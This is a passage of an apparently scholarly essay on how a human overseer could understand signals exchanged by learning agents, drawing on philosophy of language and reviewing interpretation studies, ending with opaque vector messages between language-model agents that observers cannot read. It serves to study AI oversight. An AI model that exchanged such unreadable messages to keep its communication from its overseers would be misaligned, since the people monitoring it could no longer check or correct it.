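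But the sender may respond to something other than what the program rewards, like the sender that saw only the color of the heavy boxes. The overseer can check this by varying the level and the pressure separately. If the sender tracks the pressure, someone still has to decide whether M1 is about the level or the pressure, and further tests of the agents can't settle that.

### Photographs and noise

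The states that seem natural to an observer can be far from what the agents use, as an early experiment with photographs shows. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated a 2017 study in which a sender and a receiver saw two photographs of different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knew which photograph was the target and sent one of 100 symbols, and the receiver had to pick the target. In a harder version, the receiver saw different photographs from the sender's, but of the same two kinds of object. The 2017 researchers hoped this would make the symbols stand for concepts, and found preliminary evidence that it did.

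A network already trained to recognize objects turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the agents received only these lists. To test whether the agents depended on the objects, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the lists with random numbers. The table shows how often the receiver picked the target. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Training | Test: same photographs | Test: different photographs | Test: noise |
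|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents trained on different photographs did slightly better with noise than with new photographs of the kind they had trained on. The noise test was easier in one respect, because both agents must have received the same noise, or they could not have done better than chance. The noise contained no beavers, so a table that translated a symbol as "beaver" could not explain how the agents succeeded.

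Bouchacourt and Baroni also measured how similar the photographs were to one another, first in the original lists of numbers and then inside each agent. When agents had learned to communicate about the same photographs, the similarities inside the sender and receiver had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with those in the original lists. For example, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the lists and -0.27 inside the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. These results count against the possibility that the agents relied on objects when there were any and on something else when there were none.

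Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the sender compares the two images and signals some low-level difference between them. If so, a decoding table that matches each symbol to an object can't be correct, because what a symbol indicates about the target depends on the other image. Their evidence is that the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 percent of noise pairs when they swapped which image was the target. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sender that gave every input a fixed name would also change its symbol whenever the two names differed, which would happen in 99 percent of pairs if it used all 100 symbols equally often. Keeping the target and replacing the other image would be a better test, since a sender with fixed names would send the same symbol, while one that compares the images would often change it.

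The rewards in this experiment do not favor object names either. In the version with the same photographs, the agents earned a reward whenever the receiver picked the target, and any difference between the two images was enough to identify it. Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest keeping the agents' internal representations closer to the input they receive. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that such experiments usually process the images with a fixed network, so they show how signals relate to that network's output and not how the agents' own perception develops. The paper varies how the agents process images and examines how their protocols change.

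## Whether knowing a correct decoding table is understanding

Suppose an overseer has ruled out every rival to the decoding table for the three-state game. The correct entry for M1 is "The state is S1 or S2", and the correct entry for M2 is "The state is S3". Several philosophers have argued that a person can have a correct translation of an expression and still not understand it. If they are right, someone could learn both entries without understanding the signals.

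### Translation into Markerese

In the 1960s, some linguists explained the meaning of a sentence by attaching symbols to it, which they called semantic markers. Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, treated these symbols as the vocabulary of an invented language, which he named Markerese. He argued as follows:

1. Semantic markers are symbols, so attaching them to an English sentence only translates it into Markerese.
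2. A person can know the Markerese translation of a sentence without knowing under what conditions the sentence would be true.
3. An account of meaning must deal with the conditions under which sentences are true.
4. Therefore, translation into Markerese is not an account of meaning.

Lewis remarked that translation into Latin might serve as well, and a decoding table could likewise be written in Latin. Suppose again that S1, S2 and S3 are low, middle and high water in a tank, and that the table pairs M1 with "Aqua alta non est", Latin for "The water is not high". An overseer who knows no Latin could memorize this entry, and learn from an expert that it is correct, without knowing what to expect in the tank when M1 arrives.

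Donald Davidson made a similar complaint in 1973 about translation manuals of the kind Quine had discussed. Someone can know which sentences of two languages match without knowing what any of them mean. Davidson wanted a theory for interpreting speakers, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes as an empirical theory of their linguistic behavior. Such a theory states when each of their sentences is true. For M1, the difference would be:

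- Translation: M1 translates as "The water is not high."
- Truth condition: M1 is true if and only if the water is not high.

The translation relates two expressions, and a person who spoke no English could know it, while the truth condition relates M1 to the water. But as Michael Dummett pointed out in 1975, one can know that a statement is true without knowing what it says, as a child may know that a formula in a physics book is true. Writing the table in Davidson's form would therefore not help a reader who could not understand the words. Dummett also held that a translation manual lets its users understand one language only by relying on their understanding of another, and that the manual does not explain what this other understanding consists in.

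This is a serious defect in a theory meant to explain what understanding is. It matters much less to an overseer, who only wants to understand the signals and can take English for granted, as a tourist with a phrase book does. Lewis himself allowed that translation into Markerese could rely on our competence as speakers of Markerese, if we ever acquired it. His argument shows that a decoding table is not a theory of meaning. But if an English speaker with the table understands the English entry, and the entry means the same as the signal, the argument gives no reason to deny that the speaker understands M1.

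### Whether the entry for M1 is good enough

The entry "The state is S1 or S2" is not much better than Markerese to a person who knows only that the game has three states with these labels. The person could conclude from M1 that the state is not S3, but could not check this by looking at the tank. A table for trained networks would have the same problem if it paired each signal with a numbered group of inputs and nobody had looked at what the groups contained.

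How much a reader learns from the entry depends on what else the reader knows about S1. A reader who knows from the payoffs only that S1 is the state in which A1 earns 7 can use the entry to advise the receiver, but cannot recognize S1 in the tank. Recognizing it requires knowing that S1 is low water, which is not enough on its own to determine which act is best.

It is also unclear what would make the entry mean the same as M1. A sentence's intension, in Lewis's terms, is the function that gives its truth value in every possible situation. If the only situations are the three states, "The state is S1 or S2" and "The state is not S3" have the same intension, because both are true in S1 and S2 and false in S3. Lewis denied that intension is the whole of meaning, because all tautologies have the same intension and it would be absurd to say that they all mean the same. To distinguish them, he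 counted how a sentence is built from its parts as part of its meaning.

M1 has no parts, so no English sentence matches it in structure. It seems more reasonable to say that M1 has only an intension, and that any sentence with the same intension is a correct entry, than to conclude that every possible entry differs from M1 in meaning. Inferentialists would disagree, because they hold that no English sentence could mean the same as a signal that plays no part in reasoning.

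The reader also has to know what kind of list the table is. Davidson claimed that learning a theory of truth conditions is enough to understand a language. Williams notes that the learner may also need to know that it is a theory of truth conditions. An overseer who found the two lines on an unmarked card might take them for passwords, even if they knew every word.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, although he knows no Chinese. Rules in English tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, and he identifies all of them by shape alone. The people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. His answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he knows only which shapes to return for which. He concludes that running a computer program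 is never enough for understanding, because he could run any program this way without understanding anything.

Like Searle in the Chinese room, an overseer with a decoding table follows rules in English for symbols recognized only by their shape. But Searle's rules lead from Chinese symbols to more Chinese symbols, whereas the overseer's lead from signals to English sentences. If someone gave Searle an English translation of every Chinese sentence, he would learn, perhaps slowly, that the story was about a man and a hamburger, so he would understand at least some of it. The Chinese room is therefore a good comparison for the overseer with the Latin table, but not for one whose table is in English.

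A person who took over the sender's job in the three-state game could be in Searle's position. Searle considers the suggestion that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. He replies that he could do that computer's work too, without knowing that some of his symbols came from a camera and others moved the robot's legs. Similarly, suppose a person sits in a closed booth with three lamps and two keys. The instructions are to press the left key when the first or second lamp lights and the right key when the third one does. The person doesn't know that the lamps are connected to a gauge in the tank, or that the keys send M1 and M2.

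The person in the booth would send the right signal every time, and could recite the sender's rule in terms of lamps and keys, without knowing that M1 had anything to do with water. An overseer with the English table would know about that connection without ever sending a signal. Carrying out the sender's rule is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the kind of understanding an overseer wants.

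This does not show that the sender network fails to understand M1. A common reply to Searle is that the man in the room is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and carry them out in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can respond that the man would then contain a second system that does understand Chinese, but Searle thinks this assumes what they need to prove. The dispute bears on whether the sender, or the sender and receiver together, understand M1, but not on whether the overseer does, because both sides agree that the man himself does not understand Chinese.

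### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that could hold an hour's conversation by searching a list. The number of conversations people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, and Block imagines that programmers have recorded every one in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

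The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

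An overseer who explains M1 by reciting the table's entry is also relying on someone else's work. The comparison with Block's machine would be fair if the overseer could do nothing more, but an overseer who understands the entry can conclude that the tank is not about to overflow, or that a gauge showing high water must be broken. The person who compiled the table need not have thought of either conclusion. The person Block mentions, who has memorized replies in Chinese but understands only English, could not draw any conclusions from them.

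The following table compares these cases with the sender that follows a fixed list.

| Who or what uses the list | Starts with | Gets from the list | Understands the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle in the room | Chinese symbols | Chinese symbols | No |
| Block's machine | A typed conversation | The next remark | No, according to Block |
| A sender with a fixed list | A state | A signal | Depends on the account of meaning |
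| An overseer with the Latin table and no Latin | A signal | A Latin sentence | No |
| An overseer with the English table | A signal | An English sentence | Yes |

Block's conclusion about his machine does not apply directly to the agents. His machine seems intelligent because a person would have to think to produce the same conversation. A person would not have to think for long to answer two signals with two acts, and after a week of playing the three-state game would probably respond as automatically as the receiver does.

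Block quotes Dummett as holding the opposite view about mechanisms, that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning as rightly as we credit a human being, even if it worked quite differently inside. On this view, a receiver that looks up its responses could understand M1 if understanding M1 requires only the right behavior, which an inferentialist would deny.

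### Getting the right answer by luck

A person can understand every word of a correct entry and still misunderstand the signal. Loar (1976) gives an example in *The semantics of singular terms*. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. They are now watching a television interview with the same man, but neither recognizes him. Smith says, "He is a stockbroker," referring to the man on television, but Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train. Jones has a true belief about the right man, but has not understood what Smith said.

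*Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference* extends the conversation to show the misunderstanding. Jones asks whether Smith knows this from what the man reads on the train. Smith replies that he was talking about the man on television and doesn't know what the other man does.

The same thing could happen to an overseer. Suppose the entry for M1 is "The water in the tank is not high", and the overseer assumes this refers to whichever tank is on the monitor. If the monitor happens to show the tank the sender is watching, the overseer correctly concludes from M1 that the water in that tank is not high. If someone then switched the monitor to another tank, the overseer would apply the next M1 to the wrong tank, although the table would still be correct.

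Loar concluded that a hearer must also think of the person or object in the way the speaker intends. Other philosophers developed this into the view that speaker and hearer must think of it in similar ways. Peet, in *Understanding, Luck, and Communicative Value*, reports a counterexample by Alex Byrne and Michael Thau. Alex and Tony independently name a hospital patient "Winston", and both think of him as the amnesiac in room 101. Neither knows that the other has seen him. When Alex says that Winston will never recover, Tony forms the right belief and thinks of the patient in exactly the same way as Alex, but only by coincidence.

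*Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference* instead attributes Jones's failure to a lack of knowledge. Jones has identified the right man but does not know that he has. This explanation suits an overseer better, because a network that receives readings from a gauge may not represent the tank in any way a person could share, but the overseer can still find out which tank the gauge is in.

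Peet also distinguishes understanding a sentence from understanding someone's utterance of it. A person who comes home to a note that reads "I am not here" in Norwegian may understand the sentence, but will not know who is absent without knowing who wrote it. A decoding table can give at most the equivalent of sentence meaning. To understand a particular M1, the overseer also has to know which tank it concerns. For a signal like c1, which two agents used in opposite ways, the overseer has to know who sent it.

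### Whether understanding has to be knowledge

A natural explanation of these failures is that understanding an expression is knowing what it means. Pettit's dissertation, *Understanding Language* (2001), explains why this can look like a truth about the concept of understanding. We say that people understand a word if they know what it means. If the word means "nurse", knowing what it means seems to be the same as knowing that it means "nurse".

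Dummett is a leading defender of this view. In *Use and Meaning*, Heck quotes his remark that knowledge cannot be "extruded from the philosophy of language". According to *Knowledge of the meaning-theory*, Dummett required a theory of meaning to also be a theory of understanding, so that we could ascribe knowledge of it to speakers.

Heck (1995), in *The Sense of Communication*, proposes to settle disputes about whether someone has understood by asking what understanding enables people to do. Among other things, it enables them to learn about the world from what others say. To gain true beliefs this way, they only need to identify what the speaker is talking about. Suppose Tony says that Eric Blair wrote *1984*, and Alex accepts this but thinks of Blair in a different way. As long as they mean the same man, Alex's belief cannot be false if Tony's is true. Heck argues that identifying the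 same man is not enough to pass on knowledge, and therefore not enough for understanding.

The overseer with the monitor illustrates the difference. While the monitor shows the right tank, every M1 gives the overseer a true belief about that tank. But the overseer does not know that M1 is about that tank, so they do not learn the water level from M1 in the way Heck has in mind.

Pettit later argued that understanding does not require knowledge. He imagines a traveler in Germany who asks an old man what "Krankenschwester" means. The man correctly replies in English, "It means nurse," but he knows no English and gives every tourist this answer, whatever the question. The traveler's belief about the word is true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge. Yet when someone says "Die Krankenschwester ist nett", the traveler correctly takes it to mean that the nurse is nice. Pettit concludes that the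 traveler understands the word.

Suppose an overseer similarly gets a decoding table from a faulty program, which filled in both entries at random and happened to get them right. The overseer trusts the program and learns the table. On Pettit's view, the overseer understands M1 immediately. On the knowledge view, the overseer does not understand it yet, despite giving the same answers as someone who compiled the table from a thousand rounds.

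Green (2009), in *Language Understanding and Knowledge of Meaning*, defends the connection between understanding and knowledge by comparing words to tools. He imagines winning a gadget in a raffle and attaching it to his bicycle's power meter purely on a guess. The guess is right, so he is already disposed to use the gadget correctly, but he does not understand what it is for until he goes for a ride and sees that it works. Green thinks the traveler likewise comes to understand "Krankenschwester" only after a few conversations in which nobody seems puzzled.

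The overseer could get similar confirmation by checking the states. If the program had written "The state is S1" beside M1, the overseer would see the mistake in half of all M1s. After five M1s, the chance of having missed it would be only 1 in 32. For an overseer who can make such checks, Pettit and Green would disagree only about the first few rounds. They would continue to disagree about an overseer who could never see the states, which is when people most need a decoding table.

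Peet observes that Pettit's example is hard to reconcile with Loar's, because luck seems to prevent understanding in Loar's example but not in Pettit's. One possible explanation is that the traveler needs luck only once and will then interpret every later use of the word correctly. Jones could go wrong as soon as Smith mentioned someone else on television. The overseer with the random table is like the traveler, while the overseer with the monitor is like Jones and is more likely to make a mistake later.

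### Understanding as an ability

Knowing what an expression means may also not be enough to understand it. Green imagines a reliable source telling him that a certain sentence of Hopi, a language he does not know, means that some alligators are bigger than most footballs. He would then know what the sentence means, but he doubts that he would understand it, because he couldn't see how its meaning depends on its parts.

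This is a reason to doubt that knowing a table of whole messages amounts to understanding a protocol that combines signals. It does not count against the overseer's understanding of M1, which has no parts. Green says that understanding the simplest expressions consists in knowing how to use them properly, as understanding scissors does. He does not see this as an alternative to the knowledge view, because he thinks that knowing a fact may itself consist in knowing how to answer a question correctly.

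Green's standard and a use theory both imply that someone who understands M1 should be able to take either agent's place. The table entry "The state is S1 or S2" is enough to play the sender, but playing the receiver also requires the entry "perform A1" or knowledge of the payoffs.

The philosopher Alison Hills describes a different kind of understanding, that of why something is so. On her account, people who have it can follow an explanation, explain the matter in their own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases in which the reasons are different. She contrasts this with merely knowing why, which a person can learn from an expert without acquiring these abilities.

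### Two overseers with the same table

Suppose Ada and Ben both have a decoding table that lists, for each signal, the states in which the sender uses it and the act the receiver responds with. Both know what the states are and which tank the signals concern. As long as the game stays the same, they make the same predictions. But Ada also knows the payoffs, and she knows that the agents are still learning and tend to change their rules when they can earn more.

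The designers now raise the payoff for A2 in S2 from 6 to 12. Ben can say only what the agents did before. Ada works out that A2 will earn an average of 6 after M1, compared with 5.5 for A1, so the receiver should switch to A2. Once the receiver switches, M1 in S1 would lead to A2 and earn nothing, while M2 would lead to A3 and earn 2, so the sender should start using M2 in S1.

| Stage | M1 sent in | Response to M1 | M2 sent in | Response to M2 | Average payoff |
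|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents adapt | S1, S2 | A1 | S3 | A3 | 7 |
| After the receiver changes | S1, S2 | A2 | S3 | A3 | 7.33 |
| After the sender changes | S2 | A2 | S1, S3 | A3 | 8 |

At the last stage, neither agent can gain by changing alone. Ben's entry for M1, "The state is S1 or S2", is still true whenever the sender sends M1, although it is less precise than it could be. But his entry for M2, "The state is S3", is now false half the time.

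Ada's prediction is not certain. The agents would also average 8 if they used M1 only for S1 and M2 for both S2 and S3, and responded to M1 with A1 and to M2 with A2. They would not adopt these rules if each agent changed its rule only when that raised its own payoff, but agents that experimented more widely might. Ada should also know that agents with frozen weights would not change.

Now suppose the designers restore the original payoffs and add a third signal, M3. Ben's table has no entry for it. Ada can tell from the payoffs that M3 could help only in S2. She can also work out that the sender is likely to try it there, because the sender loses least by doing so. If the receiver at first responds to M3 with a random act, sending it will earn an average of 3.33 instead of 4 in S2, 3 instead of 7 in S1, and 5 instead of 10 in S3. Ada can therefore predict that M3 will probably replace M1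 in S2.

If Ada told Ben her conclusions, he would know what to expect from these two changes but would be no better prepared for a third. This is the difference Hills describes between learning an explanation from someone and being able to produce one.

Ben could in principle match Ada's answers using a memorized list, as Block's machine uses a stored one. But the game has nine payoffs, and if each could be any whole number from 0 to 10, the list would have to cover about 2.4 billion versions of the game. Ada needs only a method for comparing averages. Someone who correctly answered questions about a few versions chosen at random would almost certainly be using a method rather than a list.

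A defender of the knowledge view could accept all this and still say that Ben fully understands M1. People understand the word "rain" without knowing why English speakers use it or what would make them stop. Peet separates understanding a sentence from understanding a topic, which may require connected beliefs or knowing why something is so. On this view, Ada understands the game better than Ben does, but she doesn't understand the signal any better.

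This is a good defense of Ben if the meaning of M1 is just the set of states in which the sender uses it. It is less convincing on the functional account. Without the payoffs, Ben cannot work out that the functional content of M1 is S1 alone, so on that account he is missing part of what M1 means.

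## Which account an overseer's understanding should satisfy

Whether Ben's understanding of M1 is as good as Ada's depends partly on what he wants to do with the signal. An overseer may want to learn the state the sender saw, predict the receiver's act, tell when a signal is false, predict how the agents will use the signal in new conditions, or hold the sender accountable for what it meant. These aims require different knowledge of the signal, so an overseer can achieve one and fail at another.

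### Matching accounts to aims

| What the overseer wants to do | Account that serves this aim | What the overseer has to know about M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the state | Informational content about states | S1 and S2 each have a probability of 1/2 |
| Predict the receiver's act | Informational content about acts | The receiver performs A1 |
| Tell when a signal is false | Functional content, or content from common interest | Which states count as correct uses |
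| Foresee new uses | Use, with the payoffs and training that explain it | Why the agents keep their rules, and whether they can still change |
| Hold the sender to what it meant | Speaker meaning and inferential role | What the sender was trying to achieve, and what it would take back if challenged |

Suppose Cara has only watched the receiver and Dan has only watched the sender. Cara knows that A1 follows M1 and A3 follows M2, so she always predicts the act correctly, but she can't infer anything from M1 about the water in the tank. Dan always knows whether the water is high, but he can't predict what the receiver will do. If they learned the payoffs, Dan could calculate that A1 is the best response to M1, and Cara could calculate that the sender does best to use M1 in S1 and S2. Both would be right as long as the agents were rational.

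No single account is best for telling when a signal is false. Skyrms and Barrett's account counts as false only the M1s sent in S3, which are the ones most worth investigating, while the functional account also counts every M1 sent in S2. But only the functional account can treat a faulty camera's mistakes as false signals. On either account, the overseer needs another way of seeing the tank to catch a false signal when it happens.

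An overseer needs more than a record of signals to hold a sender to what it meant. If the sender uses M1 in S3, Dan can tell that something is wrong, but not whether the sender misread the state or read it correctly and wanted the receiver to perform A1 anyway. A sender that follows a fixed list has no intentions, so the overseer can only repair it. A language-model agent may have had a plan, and the overseer could ask it to withdraw the signal and any conclusions the agent drew from it. Yuan and colleagues found that current message standards often leave such checks to prompts and custom code.

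### One standard, several standards or a demanding one

Someone who wants a single standard for all these purposes will probably choose belief about the world. On this view, a person understands M1 if it leads them to assign the right probabilities to the states. Andreas, Dragan and Klein chose this standard for their translator. Its advantage is that Dan's knowledge, unlike Cara's, stays useful for purposes the agents were never trained for, such as deciding whether to open a valve.

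Researchers can apply the same standard to what a receiver believes. In *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), the listener keeps an internal estimate of its surroundings, and a decoder network turns that estimate into a picture. Different messages produce pictures of different places, such as the end of the left corridor or the top of the right one, so an observer can see what a message leads the listener to expect.

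Someone can meet this standard by having all the right beliefs about the state and still be wrong about the agents, as Dan might be about a frozen receiver. A defender can reply that beliefs about the payoffs, or about the receiver answering M1 with A1, are also beliefs about the world. That is true, but the standard then covers everything about the game. Nobody meets all of it, so an overseer who claims to understand M1 still has to say which of these beliefs they have, which is hard to distinguish from having several standards.

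A pluralist accepts several standards for understanding a signal and asks people who claim to understand one to say which standard they mean. Planer and Godfrey-Smith's view that a signal can have more than one genuine content suggests this position. For a pluralist, Cara understands M1 as a guide to the receiver, Dan understands it as a guide to the tank, and there is no further question about which of them really understands it.

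Critics can object that pluralism makes it too easy to say "we understand the protocol". Developers could run several analyses, find one that gives a good result, and claim to understand the protocol in that sense. Most of their audience would assume that they could also predict what the agents will do next. A pluralist can reply that the overseer's aim determines the standard, so developers should choose that standard before they see the results and name a test they could have failed. This answers the objection if developers follow the rule, but the word "understand" will still suggest more than a single test can support. A specific claim, such as "we can identify the state from the signal in two rounds out of three", would often be clearer.

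A more demanding view, which a follower of Brandom or Grice might hold, reserves "understanding" for cases where there are commitments or intentions to grasp. This is close to what people normally mean by understanding someone, and it would discourage overseers from treating a lookup policy as if it had made a promise.

But on the demanding view, nobody can understand M1 if it involves no commitments or intentions. Ada would understand it no better than someone who had never heard of the game. Defenders of the view can accept this and say that Ada predicts and explains M1 extremely well, but that there is nothing in it to understand, just as there is nothing to understand in the rusting of iron. This reply is consistent, but an overseer still needs a way to describe what Ada knows and a stranger does not. The demanding standard is more useful for language-model agents, which can at least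 state reasons and withdraw them.

Pluralism seems best for an overseer because, even in a game this small, meeting one aim does not guarantee meeting the others. Its usefulness depends on the quality of the tests used with it.

### Tests that an overseer could fail

The simplest test is to show someone the signal and ask for the state. In the three-state game, the best guesser names S1 or S2 after M1, and S3 after M2, and is right in two rounds out of three. Without the signals, a guesser would be right in one round out of three. So 67 percent is the highest possible score, although it might look like a partial failure.

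Someone who thinks M1 means S1 also scores 67 percent, and so does someone who thinks it means S2. The test has to ask for probabilities to distinguish them from a person who knows that both states are equally likely. One common method adds up the squared errors, so lower scores are better. A person who gives S1 and S2 a probability of 1/2 each scores 0.5 after every M1. A person who is certain of S1 scores 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1.

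To test whether someone can predict the receiver, an experimenter can replace the signal and leave everything else alone. If the state is S1 and the experimenter delivers M2 instead of M1, Cara should predict A3. Lowe and colleagues show why it matters to keep everything else fixed, using two agents whose payoffs change at random every round. One agent always announces its next act truthfully, and the other chooses the best reply. The best reply to a given announcement varies with the payoffs, so over many rounds the announcements don't correlate with the replies. An observer who relied on correlation would wrongly conclude that the second agent was not listening. Changing the announcement within a single round would reveal the mistake.

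Predicting new uses requires a change in the rewards. Suppose the agents are still learning and the designers cut the payoff for A1 in S2 from 4 to 1. A1 still earns an average of 4 after M1, compared with 3 for A2. The sender still prefers M1 in S2 because M2 would earn it nothing. An overseer who understands how the agents use M1 should therefore predict no change.

If the designers instead replace the 4 with a penalty of 2, both agents have a reason to change. The receiver would do better answering M1 with A2, which averages 3, than with A1, which averages 2.5. The sender would do better using M2 in S2, which avoids the penalty. If the sender changes first, the agents end up using M1 only for S1. If the receiver changes first, they end up using it only for S2. Both outcomes average 6, so the payoffs alone do not determine which will occur, and a good overseer would predict that either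 could.

Someone who had memorized that the functional content of M1 is S1 might fail this test by expecting the payoffs in S2 to make no difference. The functional entry is calculated from the payoffs, but knowing it is no substitute for knowing the payoffs themselves.

For signals with parts, an experimenter can remove or replace one part and see how much of the effect survives, as in the game about the professor's clothes. Zhang and Emu describe a version for messages made of numbers. They start with a message about a different problem, which should be little use to the receiver, and restore one part of the right message. They then calculate:

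share restored = (score with the part restored − score with the wrong message) / (score with the right message − score with the wrong message)

The score measures how strongly the receiver favors the answer. If it is 1 with the wrong message, 5 with the right one, and 4 when one part of the right message is restored to the wrong one, then restoring that part recovers three-quarters of the difference. An overseer who claims to know which part of a message matters can test that claim by predicting how much of the difference restoring that part will recover.

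This test is relevant to inferential role, because a receiver that draws conclusions from the parts of a message must at least respond to them separately. It does not apply to M1, which has no parts. Testing for speaker meaning requires changing what the sender expects the receiver to do and seeing whether the sender's signals change too.

### Rules, translations and probes

Three recent attempts to interpret learned protocols compare signals with what the sender saw, so they are mainly relevant to the first aim, learning the state.

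The algorithm in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* looks for rules in a speaker's messages. In one experiment, ten speakers and ten listeners learned to communicate about images that each showed two shapes. Each shape could be a square, a circle, a filled square, a filled circle or a cross, and each pair had one of four arrangements, for 100 combinations in all. The researchers collected messages about 100 images of each combination. The algorithm groups the messages by a property of the image and finds positions where the same symbol appears throughout a group. It then discards positions that hold the same symbol in every message.

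For one version of the agents, seven of the ten message positions never changed. The other three all held the same symbol when both shapes were filled but different from each other. An overseer could therefore learn from some messages that both shapes were filled, which is a modest success at learning the state, though no rule concerned how the shapes were arranged.

The method can miss useful information even when used for this purpose. It requires a symbol to appear every time, so it would miss one that went with a certain arrangement 90 percent of the time, although such a symbol would be informative. The researchers also ignored any message that a speaker used for less than 15 percent of the images of a combination. This makes the rules tidier, but it could remove the occasional mistakes that an overseer would want to notice.

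The researchers did not test the rules on the listeners, which picked the right image only 23.5 percent of the time with this version of the agents. In a second experiment, with photographs of people, animals and round objects, the listeners picked correctly about 95 percent of the time. The algorithm found between 12 and 25 rules for each speaker, including a sequence of symbols that went with skateboarding. But photographs with similar attributes did not tend to get similar messages, and the listeners may have relied on features that the researchers had not listed. One could check this by sending the skateboarding message when the target photograph shows something else, and seeing whether the listener picks a photograph of a skateboarder.

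A translation into English seems to offer more than a list of rules. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, trained a sender to describe a photograph in six symbols from a set of 64, so that a receiver could pick it out from ten photographs. They then trained a translation system on the messages and on English captions, without matching captions to messages. Part of the training was to translate a text into the other language and back, and recover the original.

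The researchers scored each translation by its overlap with captions that people had written for the same photograph. On BLEU, a standard measure of shared word sequences, the translations averaged between 6.1 and 9.2, depending on the game. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. Chinese captions translated by the same method scored 5.7, so the agents' messages were about as easy to translate as a human language when there were no paired examples to learn from. On an automatic measure of how well a text fits an image, the best translations scored 0.19, translations of the untrained agents' messages scored 0.15, and real captions scored 0.29. The best translations therefore closed less than a third of the gap between the untrained agents' messages and real captions.

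These scores are evidence that the messages carry information about the main subject of a photograph, but weaker evidence that any particular translation is accurate. A system trained on thousands of captions can use what usually appears together in photographs to add details that were not in the message, and the score goes up when such a guess happens to be right. One translation ended with "and a mouse" although there was no mouse in the picture.

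A translation can also score well while leaving out everything the receiver needs. In one version of the game, all ten photographs showed the same kind of thing, such as giraffes. The receiver still found the right one 70.5 percent of the time, so the messages must have distinguished between similar photographs. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents used features like the camera angle or the background. "A giraffe standing in a field" would resemble the human captions for many giraffe photographs, but would not help anyone choose between them.

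A better test would give a person the translation and the same ten photographs. If the person also chose correctly about 70 percent of the time, the translation would have preserved the information the receiver used. Levy and colleagues suggest a related test for future work, in which the receiver gets a message translated into English and back. Either test would have to be repeated for each new pair of agents. Levy and colleagues' system performed differently on protocols from different training runs of the same game, which suggests that the agents developed a new code each time.

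The third study, Zhang's *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), used a probe, a small program trained to recover some fact from a signal. Two agents moved on a five-by-five grid and succeeded when both were on the treasure's square at the same time. Each agent saw its own position and the treasure but not its partner, and could send one of four symbols at every step. From the symbols the agents had learned to send, the probe identified an agent's situation 58 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. It was always right when the agents had to follow a fixed code that Zhang had designed.

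Zhang takes the gap between 58 and 100 percent as a sign that the learned code is opaque to people, but as with M1, the score should be compared with the best that any interpreter could get. Two of the four symbols made up 77 percent of the signals. If the four situations were equally common and the probe saw one symbol at a time, it could have been right at most 73 percent of the time, because each of the two common symbols could identify at most one situation. Much of the gap may therefore reflect information missing from the symbols rather than a failure to interpret them. Zhang's other measurements also call for caution, since the paper reports 2.6 bits of entropy for the learned symbols, and the maximum for four symbols is 2 bits.

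The agents with the learned code needed an average of 28.7 steps to succeed, a third fewer than the 43.2 steps with the fixed code. Zhang concludes that the learned symbols suit the way the agents process information. But neither agent needed a message, because each could see the treasure, walk to it in at most eight steps and wait for its partner. If a receiver can do as well as possible without using the messages, the symbols may have no functional content, like the ignored messages in Lowe and colleagues' experiment. The probe's result supports a claim about what an observer can learn from the symbols. Testing whether they also influence the partner would require changing them during a game.

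### Vectors between language models

Some language-model agents exchange numerical messages, which can include hidden states. *Beyond tokens* (2026) explains that these states encode the sender's intermediate reasoning. Such messages contain no words to look up, so researchers swap messages and watch how the receiver responds.

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, studied models that write by repeatedly revising a whole text. The sender compressed its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers each. The researchers left the models unchanged and trained only the parts that write and read these vectors. In one task, the receiver was told which of ten codes it needed, but only its partner had the list, so the agents had to exchange a request and a reply. In another, each agent had one of the two facts needed to answer a science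 question. The table shows how often the receiver was right.

| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of facts (small model) | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Finding a code | 9.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

In two of the three tasks, the receivers did worse with the wrong message than with no message, so they were using what the messages contained. When the researchers changed a code in the partner's list, the receiver gave the changed code every time. Gazzaev and colleagues point out that nobody had to translate the vectors to learn this.

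This meets the standard for predicting the receiver, but only for someone who knows what the sender saw. The researchers predicted the answer from the altered list, not the vectors. An overseer who found the same vectors in a log, without the list, would have no basis for a prediction. A swap can therefore show that a message has content that matters to the receiver without enabling an observer to read it.

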